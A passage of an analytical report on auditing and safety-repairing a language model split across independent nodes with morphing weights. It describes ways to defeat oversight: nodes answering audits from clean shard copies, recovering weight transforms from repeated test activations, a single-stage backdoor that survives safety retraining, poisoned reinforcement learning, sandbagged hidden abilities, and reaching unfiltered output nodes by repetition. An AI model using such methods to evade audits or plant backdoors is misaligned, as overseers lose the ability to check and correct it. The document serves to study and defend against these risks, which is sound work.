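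Replicas weaken the test further. If one answer in 16 comes from an altered model, the distance in step 4 shrinks by a factor of 16 squared, or 256, and a sample of 250 answers would almost certainly miss it. Similar faults happen at ordinary companies, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its Claude models at the worst point and went unnoticed for weeks. The test may also do worse in practice than in Gao and colleagues' simulations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that on smaller models the test detected coarser number formats less than 20% of the time, often no better than chance. Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different.

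### More sensitive tests

A tester can detect much smaller changes if the service also reports log probabilities, which show how much probability the model gave each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" as a prompt, asks for a single token, and compares the average log probabilities at two dates. The paper compares this test with Gao and colleagues' test and a set of algebra questions on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume a test every hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

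| Test | What the service must return | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' comparison | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities for one token | Text and log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but an unextractable network might well withhold the log probabilities the test requires. Such a network earns money by keeping its weights secret, and Chauvin and colleagues note that others have used log probabilities to work out the width of a model's layers and to recover its output layer. Most commercial services seem to withhold them anyway. Only 23% of those that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned them.

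Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model from its text output alone, without log probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A very small change to the model breaks the tie, so it returns the same token every time or a different token appears. To find such prompts, the tester sends random ones three times each and keeps those that get different answers, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tried. They report about the same accuracy as tests that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests.

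This sensitivity could be a problem on a split network. Each morphing step changes the rounding errors slightly, which might be enough to change the outcome of a near-tie. The machines also change whenever one contributor replaces another, and Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability test does not distinguish changes in the model from changes in hardware or software. A tester could spread the first month's requests over many morphing intervals and many hours so that the baseline includes this noise. No one has run either test on a morphing model, so it is unknown whether the remaining signal would be strong enough.

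### Checking the computation itself

Statistical tests compare large numbers of answers and can't verify any single one. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes them from checks in which the verifier also knows the random seed, the number from which the service generates its random choices. A verifier with the seed and the reference model can work out nearly every token the service should have produced, but in an unextractable network the reference model exists only across the nodes. Four other approaches try to verify the computation. Claims about how any of them would perform under morphing are inferences.

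Activation fingerprints, such as TOPLOC, are compressed records of the activations behind an answer. A checker with the same weights repeats the calculation and compares the records. If they match, the answer very probably came from those weights, which is far more than comparing outputs can establish. But an outsider doesn't have the weights, so only another set of nodes in the same network could run this check. Morphing also rotates the activations at every stage boundary, so a fingerprint from one interval won't match one from the next unless it records only properties that rotation doesn't change, such as lengths.

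In refereed recomputation, as in Verde, two or more parties do the same work. If their results differ, they search for the first step at which they disagree, and a referee repeats only that step. This suits a split model quite well because the referee needs just one shard. If at least one party is honest, the method shows that a node calculated correctly from weights the parties accept. However, a referee who arrives after the next morphing step needs the old shard, and anyone who has the same shard from before and after a step can usually calculate the transform between them, which the nodes are supposed to discard. The network would have to settle disputes before the next morphing step or give up some of its protection against theft.

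Attestation is a signed statement from a computer's hardware about which software the computer is running. By itself, it shows that a node ran the approved program, not that the node had the right weights. In principle, the hardware could also sign a record of every morphing step, giving the shard's hash before and after the step and confirming that the program made no other change. An unbroken chain of these records would link the current shards to the ones a tester examined, and so serve the same purpose as the file hash. But every node would need suitable hardware, and everyone would have to trust its manufacturer.

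Cryptographic proofs would suit the problem best, because they can show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. The obstacle has been the amount of computation they require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. That figure is four years old and a poor guide to how long a proof takes now, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction uses billions of weights. An unextractable model would require still more computation, since the network would also have to prove, at every morphing step, that the new shards are only a transformed version of the old ones.

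## Can the model's internals be examined when its layers sit with different parties?

Every very large model runs on many machines at once, and researchers can still examine it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion weights, which needs a terabyte of graphics memory. Using that many machines is an engineering problem, but one organisation usually runs them all. In a split network, the machines belong to people who may not trust the auditor or one another. If the network also morphs its weights, the activations change form with them.

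Nodes that cooperate can examine some of what the model does, because each node has to receive activations in a usable form to do its work. Long and colleagues warn that unextractable models rule out safety checks on the activations, which is correct for an outsider who can only send prompts. Nobody is known to have had cooperating nodes examine a morphing model, so the results have to be worked out from the published equations.

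### What the tools need

The simplest tool for examining a model's internals is the probe, the kind of classifier that the blue team used in the sandbagging game. A researcher trains it to tell two kinds of text apart, such as true and false statements, from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that represents activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features", some of which people can interpret. Both tools need activations from only one point in the model, but the autoencoder needs them from a great deal of text.

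Other tools change the activations. To steer a model, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one point in the model, for instance to make it more honest. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. Repeating this at many points shows where the model keeps a piece of information.

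Some methods use gradients, which require a backward pass through all the later layers. In weight analysis, the researcher studies the weights without running the model, and so needs the shards themselves.

These experiments can change individual values deep inside a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks. Their code prompts the model with "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in block 17 to 10. (A neuron here is a single number inside a block's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately.) This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

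### What an observer sees between stages

Pluralis-8B also has 32 blocks. They are divided into seven stages, with boundaries after blocks 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26. Someone who observes only the traffic between stages sees the activations at six of the 31 gaps between blocks, and nothing inside any block. Block 17 is in the fourth stage, so this observer could not run the three-neuron experiment on Pluralis-8B without help from a node that holds that stage.

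The activations at the six boundaries are complete, though. Agora compresses them a hundredfold, from 5,120 numbers per token to about 51, but Avraham and colleagues explain that the receiver can restore them without loss. The model is designed so that each block adds to the activations only along 51 shared directions, and the sender and receiver both have the fixed values that make up the rest. An observer who also had these directions and values could train a probe or a sparse autoencoder at a boundary about as well as at the same place in an ordinary model.

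The computation between two boundaries is harder to examine. Each block adds two results to a running total, one from its attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and one from its feed-forward network. An observer can subtract the activation at one boundary from the activation at the next, but this gives only the sum of everything the stage added. For a body stage of four blocks, that sum combines eight results, which the observer can't separate.

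Patching has the same limit. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is", and swaps only the activation for the country's name between the two runs. If the swap changes the answer when made after block 10 but not after block 14, the model has moved the information to another token in blocks 11 to 14. That narrows the search to the third stage. Finding which block or part of the attention mechanism moved it requires the cooperation of a node in that stage.

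In the Pluralis-8B run, the trainers relayed all activations and gradients and kept a copy of each activation until the backward pass. Pluralis could therefore have run probes, steering and coarse patching at the boundaries without asking any contributor, though Avraham and colleagues don't report that it did. An auditor who works with gradients would have to use the same replicas for the forward and backward passes, because replicas differ slightly and another one would calculate a somewhat different gradient. For this reason, Avraham and colleagues sent each backward pass to the nodes that had run the forward pass. In the September version of Agora, nodes send activations directly to one another, so an auditor would need their help even at the boundaries.

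### What morphing does to a probe

A probe is a list of numbers, one for each number in the activation. To get a reading, the researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In the earlier example, the first stage sent the activation z = (3, 4), and the transform T = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] was a quarter turn. The probe w = (1, 0) gives a reading equal to the first number in the activation.

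| | Activation | Probe | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before morphing | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| After morphing, old probe | (−4, 3) | (1, 0) | −4 |
| After morphing, transformed probe | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 |

If a positive reading meant that the model believed its own statement, the old probe would now indicate the opposite. In a full-size model, the old probe's output would be close to noise. When Long and colleagues applied their random orthogonal transforms to random matrices, the results were almost at right angles to the originals. A stored dictionary of features would fail for the same reason, and a stored steering vector would push the model in an arbitrary direction.

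The last row works because the transform and its inverse cancel: (zT)(T⁻¹w) = zw. The nodes on either side of a boundary briefly know T during each morphing step, so they could apply its inverse to the probe before discarding T. This would take very little computation, but anyone who saw the probe before and after would learn something about T. One probe reveals only a little, but a dictionary reveals all of T if it has as many independent features as the activation has numbers, and researchers usually make their dictionaries larger than that. The nodes would have to keep the dictionary to themselves and report only which features were active.

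Orthogonal transforms preserve the angles between activations as well as their lengths. If a second input gives the activation (4, 3), the quarter turn makes it (−3, 4), and multiplying the two activations entry by entry and adding the results still gives 24. If two activations came from the same interval, an auditor could therefore compare them to check, for example, whether the model represents a user's request and the same request in a safety test similarly. The auditor could also train a new probe in each interval, which should be about as accurate as the old one.

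Morphing interferes more with comparisons between layers. In an ordinary transformer, all blocks add to the same running total, so researchers can compare a direction in block 10 with one in block 20, or use the output layer to translate a middle activation into words. After morphing, each boundary has its own accumulated rotation, so neither method works unless someone supplies the transforms that connect the two layers.

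Some values inside a stage don't change. In the earlier example, the second stage multiplied the activation it received by its own weights and got 11 both before and after the quarter turn. The same happens in a real transformer under Long and colleagues' equations. The weights that feed the neurons absorb the inverse of the transform, so the neurons keep the same values, apart from rounding. The attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the others, also stay the same. If Llama-3.1-8B were morphed, the three-neuron experiment should still work with the same neuron numbers. A probe or dictionary trained on neurons would also keep working.

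An auditor of a morphing model should therefore ask for readings from inside the stages, where stored tools keep working, although only the nodes can take those readings. Stored tools stop working every 30 seconds at the boundaries between stages, which are the easiest place for an outsider to observe an ordinary split model.

A node can also analyse the weights of its own shard. Orthogonal transforms preserve each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. But tracing a calculation through several stages requires shards that fit together, and the design is meant to prevent any one party from obtaining them.

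### Repeatable audits and the bridge matrix

Auditors like to reuse the same test set because any difference in the results must then come from the model. In an unextractable model, this creates a security problem. Long and colleagues point out that if the same input passes through the model on two dates, the activations at a boundary differ only by the transforms applied in between. Anyone with enough of these pairs of activations can calculate the bridge matrix that connects the two dates.

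Two pairs are enough for the two-number example. Suppose a test set produces the activations (1, 0) and (3, 4) in March, and (0, 1) and (−4, 3) in June.

1. Multiplying (1, 0) by a matrix gives the matrix's top row. The top row of the bridge is therefore (0, 1).
2. Multiplying (3, 4) by the matrix gives three times the top row plus four times the bottom row. Taking 3 × (0, 1) away from (−4, 3) leaves (−4, 0), so the bottom row is (−1, 0).

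The result is the quarter turn. The calculation gives the combined effect directly, so it would be the same if the network had morphed thousands of times between March and June. The boundaries in the Llama test model are 2,048 numbers wide, so 2,048 tokens with independent activations, or roughly 1,500 words of text, would be enough. Long and colleagues concede that such an attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero. Someone with mismatched shards of every stage and the bridges between them could assemble the model with very little computation.

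The nodes on both sides of a boundary also see the activations, so the danger extends beyond the auditor's own records. A participant who held the third stage in March and the fourth in June, under different names, could have saved the activations when the auditor ran the test set. Black-box tests that repeat their prompts have the same side effect, including the monthly comparison of outputs, which must run each prompt at least twice.

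Long and colleagues reply that identical inputs are very unlikely in normal use, because training draws at random from a huge dataset and the network sends users' requests through different replicas. An attacker who also controls a node earlier in the model could force the same activations at two dates by sending false ones. They suggest comparing each node's activations with those from earlier intervals and from other replicas of the same stage, and expelling nodes that look suspicious. They also note that most training changes the weights, so even the same input would not give exactly matching activations.

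This is a reasonable answer to chance repetition, but a fixed test set repeats inputs on purpose. The suggested check wouldn't flag it, because the activations are genuine. To compare activations from different intervals, it would also have to rely on lengths, angles and other properties that morphing preserves.

An auditor could write new questions of the same kind for each test. This would remove the exact pairs but make the comparison less precise, and it may not remove the leak. Activations from similar texts tend to vary in similar directions, and those directions rotate with the model, so someone with many recordings from both dates could try to estimate the transform by matching the directions. Long and colleagues analyse only identical activations, and nobody has shown how accurate such an estimate would be.

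The auditor could also store less, keeping only a table of the lengths of the test activations and the angles between them. If the transforms are orthogonal, the table would be the same in March and June, so it would reveal nothing about the bridge. The auditor could still use it to check whether the model had changed how it represents the test questions, and to train some kinds of probe. Recorded neuron values also stay the same, but they are less safe to share because someone with the right shard could use them to work back towards the activations at the boundary.

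None of this stops the nodes from saving what passes through them. To repeat a fixed test set safely, the auditor has to keep the activations away from anyone who might collect shards, and whether that is possible depends on who runs the experiment.

### Experiments run by the nodes

The nodes could run the auditor's experiments and return only the results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have built such a service for ordinary models with public weights. Researchers write an experiment in NNsight, a program that turns it into a file listing the activations to read or change and the values to return. They send the file to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service, which inserts these steps into the model's normal calculation.

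NDIF has already let researchers examine the internals of a model whose weights sat on several machines. It split Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, into many shards, sent the full experiment to each shard and collected the results. NDIF divided individual layers between machines, whereas Agora divides the sequence of layers, but the same principle applies. The more important difference is that NDIF ran the whole cluster, so researchers had to trust only one host.

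NDIF's speed is encouraging. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that its communication delay was roughly the same whatever the model's size. For models with at least 3 billion weights, patching through NDIF was faster than on the researchers' own computing node. They also compared NDIF with Petals, a peer-to-peer network in which volunteers' machines each hold some of a model's layers. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary queries, but NDIF was much faster at patching because the activations stayed on the server. Both systems ran on a single machine with one graphics card, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would perform on a real network of volunteers.

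Petals shows that researchers can experiment on the internals of a model divided by layers, at least when participants cooperate. An unextractable network would need stricter rules about what an experiment can return, because researchers who could save any value could save activations and calculate the bridges from them. The network might allow only single readings, such as a probe's score.

A more serious problem is that a node could secretly alter its shard and keep a clean copy to use for audits. Comparing several replicas would catch a single node that made up its answers, but not one that ran the experiment correctly on the clean copy. Node-run experiments are a good way to study a model when most participants want to know how it behaves, but they provide weak evidence against a participant who is hiding something. They also let the nodes see any test set the auditor reuses.

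### Auditors who run nodes

An auditor who ran a node in every stage would depend less on the participants' honesty. This would take seven machines for a model the size of Pluralis-8B. Agora required contributors to have a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, so the hardware would be cheap, although the first and last stages need more than the stages between them.

The auditor could send a test set along its own route through the seven nodes and use every tool at every point. No other participant would see the activations, so the auditor could safely repeat the same questions each month. Because the nodes would take part in every morphing step, the auditor could update its own probes and dictionaries. It could also check other replicas by giving them the same activation as its own node and comparing the results. This requires the replicas to use the same transforms, as they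 must if any of them can pass data to any node in the next stage. A dishonest node that recognised a check could still answer it from a clean copy, so the auditor would have to hide its checks among ordinary traffic.

The drawback is that an auditor with seven nodes, one in each of the seven stages, would hold the whole model, as Pluralis did with Pluralis-8B. Participants who trust an auditor with the weights can no longer claim that no single party has them, and a thief would need to break into only one organisation.

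Seven auditors could each run one node and promise not to pool their shards. Each could examine the internals of its own stage, and together they could follow a request through the model by exchanging readings instead of weights. But if several of them colluded, they would be more dangerous than other coalitions, because permanent nodes can log every transform at their boundaries.

### A copy in sealed hardware

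A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that its owner can't inspect. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and uses attestation to show which program is running there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares this technology with cryptographic methods and changes to the model, such as watermarks, and concludes that it is currently the only practical way to protect language models while they run. The paper covers models on rented cloud servers, but an auditor of a split model could use the same hardware.

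Participants would first agree on an audit program and check its code. At an agreed moment between two morphing steps, one node from each stage would save a copy of its shard and send it, encrypted, to the sealed machine. The program would assemble the model, run the approved experiments, release the results and delete the weights. A body stage of Pluralis-8B has roughly a billion weights, so at 16-bit precision the upload would take about 80 seconds at 200 megabits per second. The network could safely morph during the upload because all the copies would come from the same interval.

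This would allow the most thorough audit. The program could calculate gradients, analyse weights across all the stages and retrain the copy to look for hidden abilities. Retraining was the method that worked best against sandbagging. The program could also repeat the same test set every month without showing the activations to any participant, and it would have a defined version of the model to report on. The 8.6 billion weights of Pluralis-8B take up about 17 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on one graphics card. A model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes and need a cluster of sealed machines.

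Everyone would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the people who checked the program. An undiscovered flaw could expose the whole model at once. The nodes could also send clean shards while serving altered ones, so the auditor would have to compare the copy's answers with the network's. The design would no longer meet Long and colleagues' standard that a full set of weights should never exist in any one place. If the hardware worked, it would still meet a less strict standard, that no person can read the full set.

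### Computing without revealing the weights

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Each party splits its secret numbers into random-looking parts held by different computers. For example, 3 might be split into 10 and −7. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the parts it has. Multiplication is harder and requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

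In principle, this would let an auditor get a probe reading from anywhere in the model without anyone seeing the weights, the activations or the probe, but it is far too slow for a full audit. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per generated token with three parties. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each would take about 174 days. Long and colleagues cite up to six tokens a second for Petals, which lacks this protection, on a model ten times as large. PUMA also assumes that all parties follow the procedure, even if they try to learn more than they should, which is optimistic when the parties are strangers on the internet.

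Newer systems are faster but still too slow. *From Models to Services* notes that most tests of such methods still use models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million weights, and that delays remain orders of magnitude longer than for normal computation. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system that ran the larger version of BERT on two servers, each with a current graphics card, in about a quarter less time than the best earlier method of its kind. Adding parties also increases delays. In one test in *Federated Inference* (2026), a very small network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, not counting the time needed to send messages over a network.

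An auditor might need secure computation only for the last step, multiplying an activation by a probe, while the nodes run the model normally. That step takes a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for the whole calculation. The auditor wouldn't see the activation or be able to store it, and the node wouldn't learn what the auditor was looking for. Nobody appears to have built this for a split model. The method wouldn't stop a node from supplying a false activation, and the probe would have to read neurons inside a stage or be updated at each morphing step.

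| Arrangement | What the auditor can examine | Who must be trusted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run by the nodes | Any point the nodes agree to read or change | The nodes, to use the weights they really serve | Little extra computing, but nodes see repeated tests |
| Auditor nodes in every stage | All weights and activations on the auditor's own route | The auditor, who holds a coherent set | At least one machine per stage |
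| Copy in sealed hardware | Everything, including gradients and the effects of retraining | The chip maker and those who check the program | Enough sealed machines for one full copy |
| Secure multi-party computation | Agreed results only | Enough parties to follow the procedure and not collude | About five minutes per token at 7 billion weights in PUMA |

For a morphing model, the sealed copy seems the best of these for a thorough periodic audit, because it is the only one that offers full access at a practical speed without giving a person the weights. It is less suited to continuous monitoring, because it examines a copy rather than the traffic. The nodes could monitor the traffic by running probes on neurons, which would add little overhead, and a few auditor nodes could check the results.

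The network would have to plan for any of these arrangements before launch. Nodes need software that can take readings, accept an auditor or export a shard to an approved machine, and participants have to agree on who may request these actions. If the software is missing when a problem appears, the auditor has to persuade enough independent owners to install it. To get a full copy of the model, the auditor needs at least one owner in every stage to agree.

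## Can unsafe behaviour be trained out, and who could undo the repair?

When an audit finds a fault, the usual remedy is more training. This would take little computing on a split model, but getting many independent owners to adopt the corrected weights and keep them is harder. A single participant may also be able to weaken the correction without assembling the model. Nobody is known to have given a morphing model safety training, so the procedure described here is inferred from Agora and from Long and colleagues' equations. The results on tampering come from experiments with small models.

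### How developers train a model to refuse

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for malware. Developers change this in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair requests with the answers they want, such as a refusal to write malware, and train the model to predict those answers. In preference training, they take two answers to the same request and train the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

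Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, describe group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to a harmful request, and the only refusal scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the refusal gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's number, so training makes the whole refusal more likely, including any odd phrase in it.

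All three methods can change either every weight in the model or only a small add-on called an adapter. A square weight matrix W as wide as Pluralis-8B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million entries. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For example, A could be 5,120 by 16 and B 16 by 5,120. The stage then calculates with W + AB, and training changes only the roughly 164,000 entries in A and B, about 0.6% of the number in W.

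### One update on a split model

Suppose Pluralis-8B had to learn to refuse requests for malware, using the system that Avraham and colleagues describe. An update with supervised examples would run as follows:

1. A trainer sends a request and the desired refusal to a node in the head. It relays the activations from stage to stage until they reach the tail, which calculates how little probability the model gave to the refusal.
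2. The tail works out how its own weights should change and returns a gradient for the activations it received. The trainer passes this to the sixth stage, along with the activations that stage had received on the way forward.
3. The node in the sixth stage repeats its forward calculation, because it kept nothing from the first time. It works out the changes to its own weights and returns a gradient for the fifth stage. This continues back to the head.
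4. Once the replicas of a stage have together seen 2,048 examples, each adjusts its weights, using only the gradients it collected itself.
5. The replicas average some of their weights every 20 steps.

Whoever runs the trainers chooses the data. In the Pluralis-8B run, that was Pluralis. Contributors in the middle stages receive only activations and gradients, so they can't easily tell safety training from training that teaches the opposite. If they voted for a particular set of safety examples, they would need another way to check that the trainers were using it.

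Agora's averaging schedule is also too slow for a short repair. A pretraining step covers 8.4 million tokens, so a repair using 100 million tokens would take only 12 steps and end before the first round of averaging. Each of the 16 replicas in a body stage would have trained on roughly a sixteenth of the examples. The network would have to average all the weights at the end, or train the repair on a few nodes and copy it to the others. Agora already does something similar to the second option when a new contributor has out-of-date weights. For its first 400 steps, the contributor receives the averages, but its own weights are excluded from them. A network could put every contributor into this mode until they all had the repair. If the repair used adapters, the network would need to send less than 1% as much data.

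### Adapters have to rotate too

Morphing would break an adapter that stayed the same while the weights around it changed. In the earlier two-number example, the first stage sends (3, 4), the second stage's weights are (1, 2), and the output is 11. Suppose a repair adds (1, −1) to the second stage's weights, so they become (2, 1) and the output becomes 10. After the quarter turn, the first stage sends (−4, 3) and the second stage's original weights become (−2, 1).

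| Adapter after the quarter turn | Second stage in total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Left at (1, −1) | (−1, 0) | 4 |
| Turned to (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 10 |

To keep the adapter working when a stage's entry matrix U becomes T⁻¹U, the node replaces A with T⁻¹A and leaves B alone. At an exit matrix, where V becomes VT, it replaces B with BT and leaves A alone. Long and colleagues don't discuss adapters, but these updates follow directly from their equations. The node could instead add AB to its weights permanently, and later morphing steps would then include the repair. A saved adapter file would be useless after further morphing, so a safety team couldn't store a tested repair and reinstall it later.

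Morphing also limits the choice of optimiser, as it does in pretraining, because nodes can't convert the squared gradients that Adam stores. Adapters may avoid this problem because the transform changes only one of their two thin matrices. A node could freeze that matrix and train the other with Adam, though nobody appears to have tried this.

### Minutes of computing, and then agreement

At Agora's pretraining rate of 170,000 tokens a second, processing 100 million tokens would take about 10 minutes. A billion tokens, only 0.2% of what Pluralis-8B processed in pretraining, would take about 98 minutes.

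Real safety training would be slower. Agora gets its speed from very large batches of long texts, whereas examples of refusals are short and developers often train on them in smaller batches. Preference training also processes two answers for every request and usually compares the model with an unchanged copy. Developers usually need more than one round of training and testing to get the mixture of examples right, because too few refusals leave the fault in place and too many make the model reject harmless requests.

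Reinforcement learning would lose the most speed because the model writes its answers one token at a time, and every token has to pass through all the stages. Agora limited contributors' round-trip delay to 80 milliseconds. With five contributor stages and a trainer relaying between them, the delay could reach 0.4 seconds per token, or more than three minutes for a 500-token answer. The network could write thousands of answers at once but would have to wait for them before each update. At that rate, a hundred rounds would add about five and a half hours.

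But even if all this made training 50 times slower, a billion tokens would take only three and a half days, so computing is not the bottleneck. Pluralis could have repaired Pluralis-8B on its own authority, since it ran the trainers and calculated the averages. In a network without an operator, the participants would first have to agree that the behaviour was a fault, choose the examples and set a time for the change.

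### What happens to nodes that refuse

Some owners will disagree with the repair, and others will be away from their machines. A replica that keeps its old shard will keep handling its share of the answers with unrepaired weights. Agora's software makes a node quit after it fails two of its last three averaging rounds, but an owner could run an altered copy without that rule. An operator such as Pluralis could still expel the node.

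The other nodes in an unextractable network can also enforce compliance by leaving a refusing node out of the next morphing step. The refusing node's shard stops fitting its neighbours' shards within 30 seconds, so it can no longer help answer queries, even if nobody can reach the machine or its owner.

This works against an isolated refuser, but a group of refusers that holds at least one replica of every stage can keep morphing among themselves and go on serving the old model. In a network with ten stages and ten replicas of each, if a share q of the nodes refuse and are spread at random, the chance that they cover every stage is (1 − (1 − q)^10)^10. That is about 1% if a tenth of the nodes refuse, 32% if a fifth do, and 75% if three in ten do. A majority that adopts a repair may therefore be unable to stop a minority from running the unrepaired model.

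### Can anyone strip the safeguards alone?

Long argues that protocol models are safer than open-weight ones because many participants would have to agree to a harmful change. Anyone who downloads open weights can remove the safeguards with a little training and pass on the result. In Protocol Learning, he writes, nobody can extract the weights, so changes have to go through the network's own governance.

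He is right about open weights. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, a published model with some safety training, on ordinary conversations about finance. Even without any attack, the resulting model answered about 20% of harmful requests. They suggest that the fine-tuning itself may have caused this. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game also shows that later training easily overrides earlier training, since a little training brought back the hidden abilities. Ordinary refusal training therefore doesn't last once someone can change the weights. Neither experiment tested safeguards built to withstand tampering, so they don't show how long those would last.

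A split model has an advantage if its weights stay in the network, because an outsider with a rented graphics card can't retrain it. But Long assumes that if nobody can take the model out, nobody can change it alone, when in fact each participant can change the shard on their own machine.

Ersoy and colleagues tested what such a participant could do. They divided the Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker only the second, where neither prompts nor answers appear as text. While the network trained on the finance conversations, the attacker altered this stage to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word in the prompt. When the prompt contained that word, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 80% to 6%. The model learned its finance task almost as well as before, so the training error would not have revealed the attack.

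The researchers then gave the finished model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The same training erased a cruder version of the attack. A repair may therefore remove one hidden fault but not another, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger word can't easily tell whether it worked.

The threat to a real network may be smaller than the experiment suggests, for two reasons. Each stage in the experiment had only one node, whereas in Agora the other replicas would have diluted the change each time they averaged. The attacker also needed a copy of the original model to prepare the attack. Anyone can get one if the network starts from a published model. If the network trains its own model from scratch and morphs it, no contributor should have a copy, so unextractability gives some protection. It doesn't protect against an owner who puts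 back an old shard from the same interval, or who alters a shard crudely and doesn't care what else breaks.

The result also offers some hope for repairs, because changing one stage might be enough to switch refusals on as well as off. Nobody has tested this on a split network. If it works, only the owners of that stage would have to adopt new weights, although the owners of the other stages would still have to help with the training. The owners of the repaired stage could also undo the repair.

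### Poisoned training and its defences

Participants can also corrupt the repair while it is under way. Blagoev and colleagues studied this in reinforcement learning among nodes that each have a whole model and exchange written answers. With one malicious node in four, the honest models showed unwanted behaviour in over 60% of their answers within 20 rounds, and in up to 100% within 50. In one test, more than half of the honest models' programs used a code library the attacker controlled. The scoring checked whether the result was correct and in the right format, so an answer with harmful content could still earn full marks.

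Between them, two defences stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write needlessly long answers, which a length limit can contain. The first checks whether the shared model would plausibly have written the answer, and the second has a separate language model read it. In a split network, no node could run the first check alone because none has the whole model. The second needs only the text, so it would be easy to use there too.

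Safety training also has several phases, and each may use data from different people. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that most earlier research studied attacks on a single phase, and models several adversaries who each poison a different phase. A network that checked its supervised examples carefully could still take in a backdoor through its preference data.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, 2026) proposes defending split models by placing trusted verifier nodes between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients each stage produces, and compares every new one with that average. It expels a node immediately for one extreme deviation or after five smaller ones, though 100 clean steps cancel a violation. In tests with models of up to 4 billion weights and up to 176 nodes, the method consistently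 scored above 90% on F1, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct.

Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest nodes run the first and last layers and that attackers are a minority in every stage. They concede that weak attacks may go undetected, but argue that these have a negligible effect on how well the model learns. This is much less reassuring for safety than for the success of the training run, because the backdoor in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment also had a negligible effect on learning. Nobody appears to have tested SENTINEL against that backdoor.

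The verifiers would be harder to use in a newer or morphing network. The trainers in the Pluralis-8B run could have done the checking, but the September version of Agora no longer sends traffic through trainers, so it would need separate verifiers. In a morphing network, the running averages would go out of date at every morphing step, as stored probes do. The verifiers would have to either compare only lengths or know the transforms, which would make the verifiers a good target for a thief.

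### Filters at the two ends

A network can also block harmful text going into or out of the model without changing the model itself. Ersoy and colleagues judged their model's answers with Llama Guard 3, a published model with 8 billion weights that labels text as safe or unsafe. A network could use a similar classifier as a filter. Because the classifier is a separate program with its own weights, whoever runs it can update it quickly without asking the owners of the middle stages.

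The filter has to run where the text is readable. That could be a gateway that checks users' credentials, a trainer, the head for requests or the tail for answers. Filters on the trainers would be easy to avoid if users could run their own, because a trainer has no weights and doesn't need a graphics card. A user with a valid credential could send requests straight to the head. A filter on the head and tail nodes is harder to get around, but every one of those nodes has to run it.

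Suppose one tail node in 16 doesn't filter its output, and the network picks a tail node at random for each answer. A user who repeats a forbidden request ten times has a 48% chance of reaching the unfiltered node at least once, and after 50 attempts the chance is 96%. If users can choose their own route, one attempt is enough. The network could require attestation that each tail node runs the filter, or limit repeated requests, but someone would have to enforce those rules too.

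Pluralis could easily have filtered a public service for Pluralis-8B, about as reliably as an ordinary company does, because it ran all 24 nodes at the model's first and last stages. It will lose that control if it opens those stages to contributors. Filters also don't remove the dangerous behaviour, so a group that splits off with a replica of every stage can serve the same model without them.

### When a repair costs money

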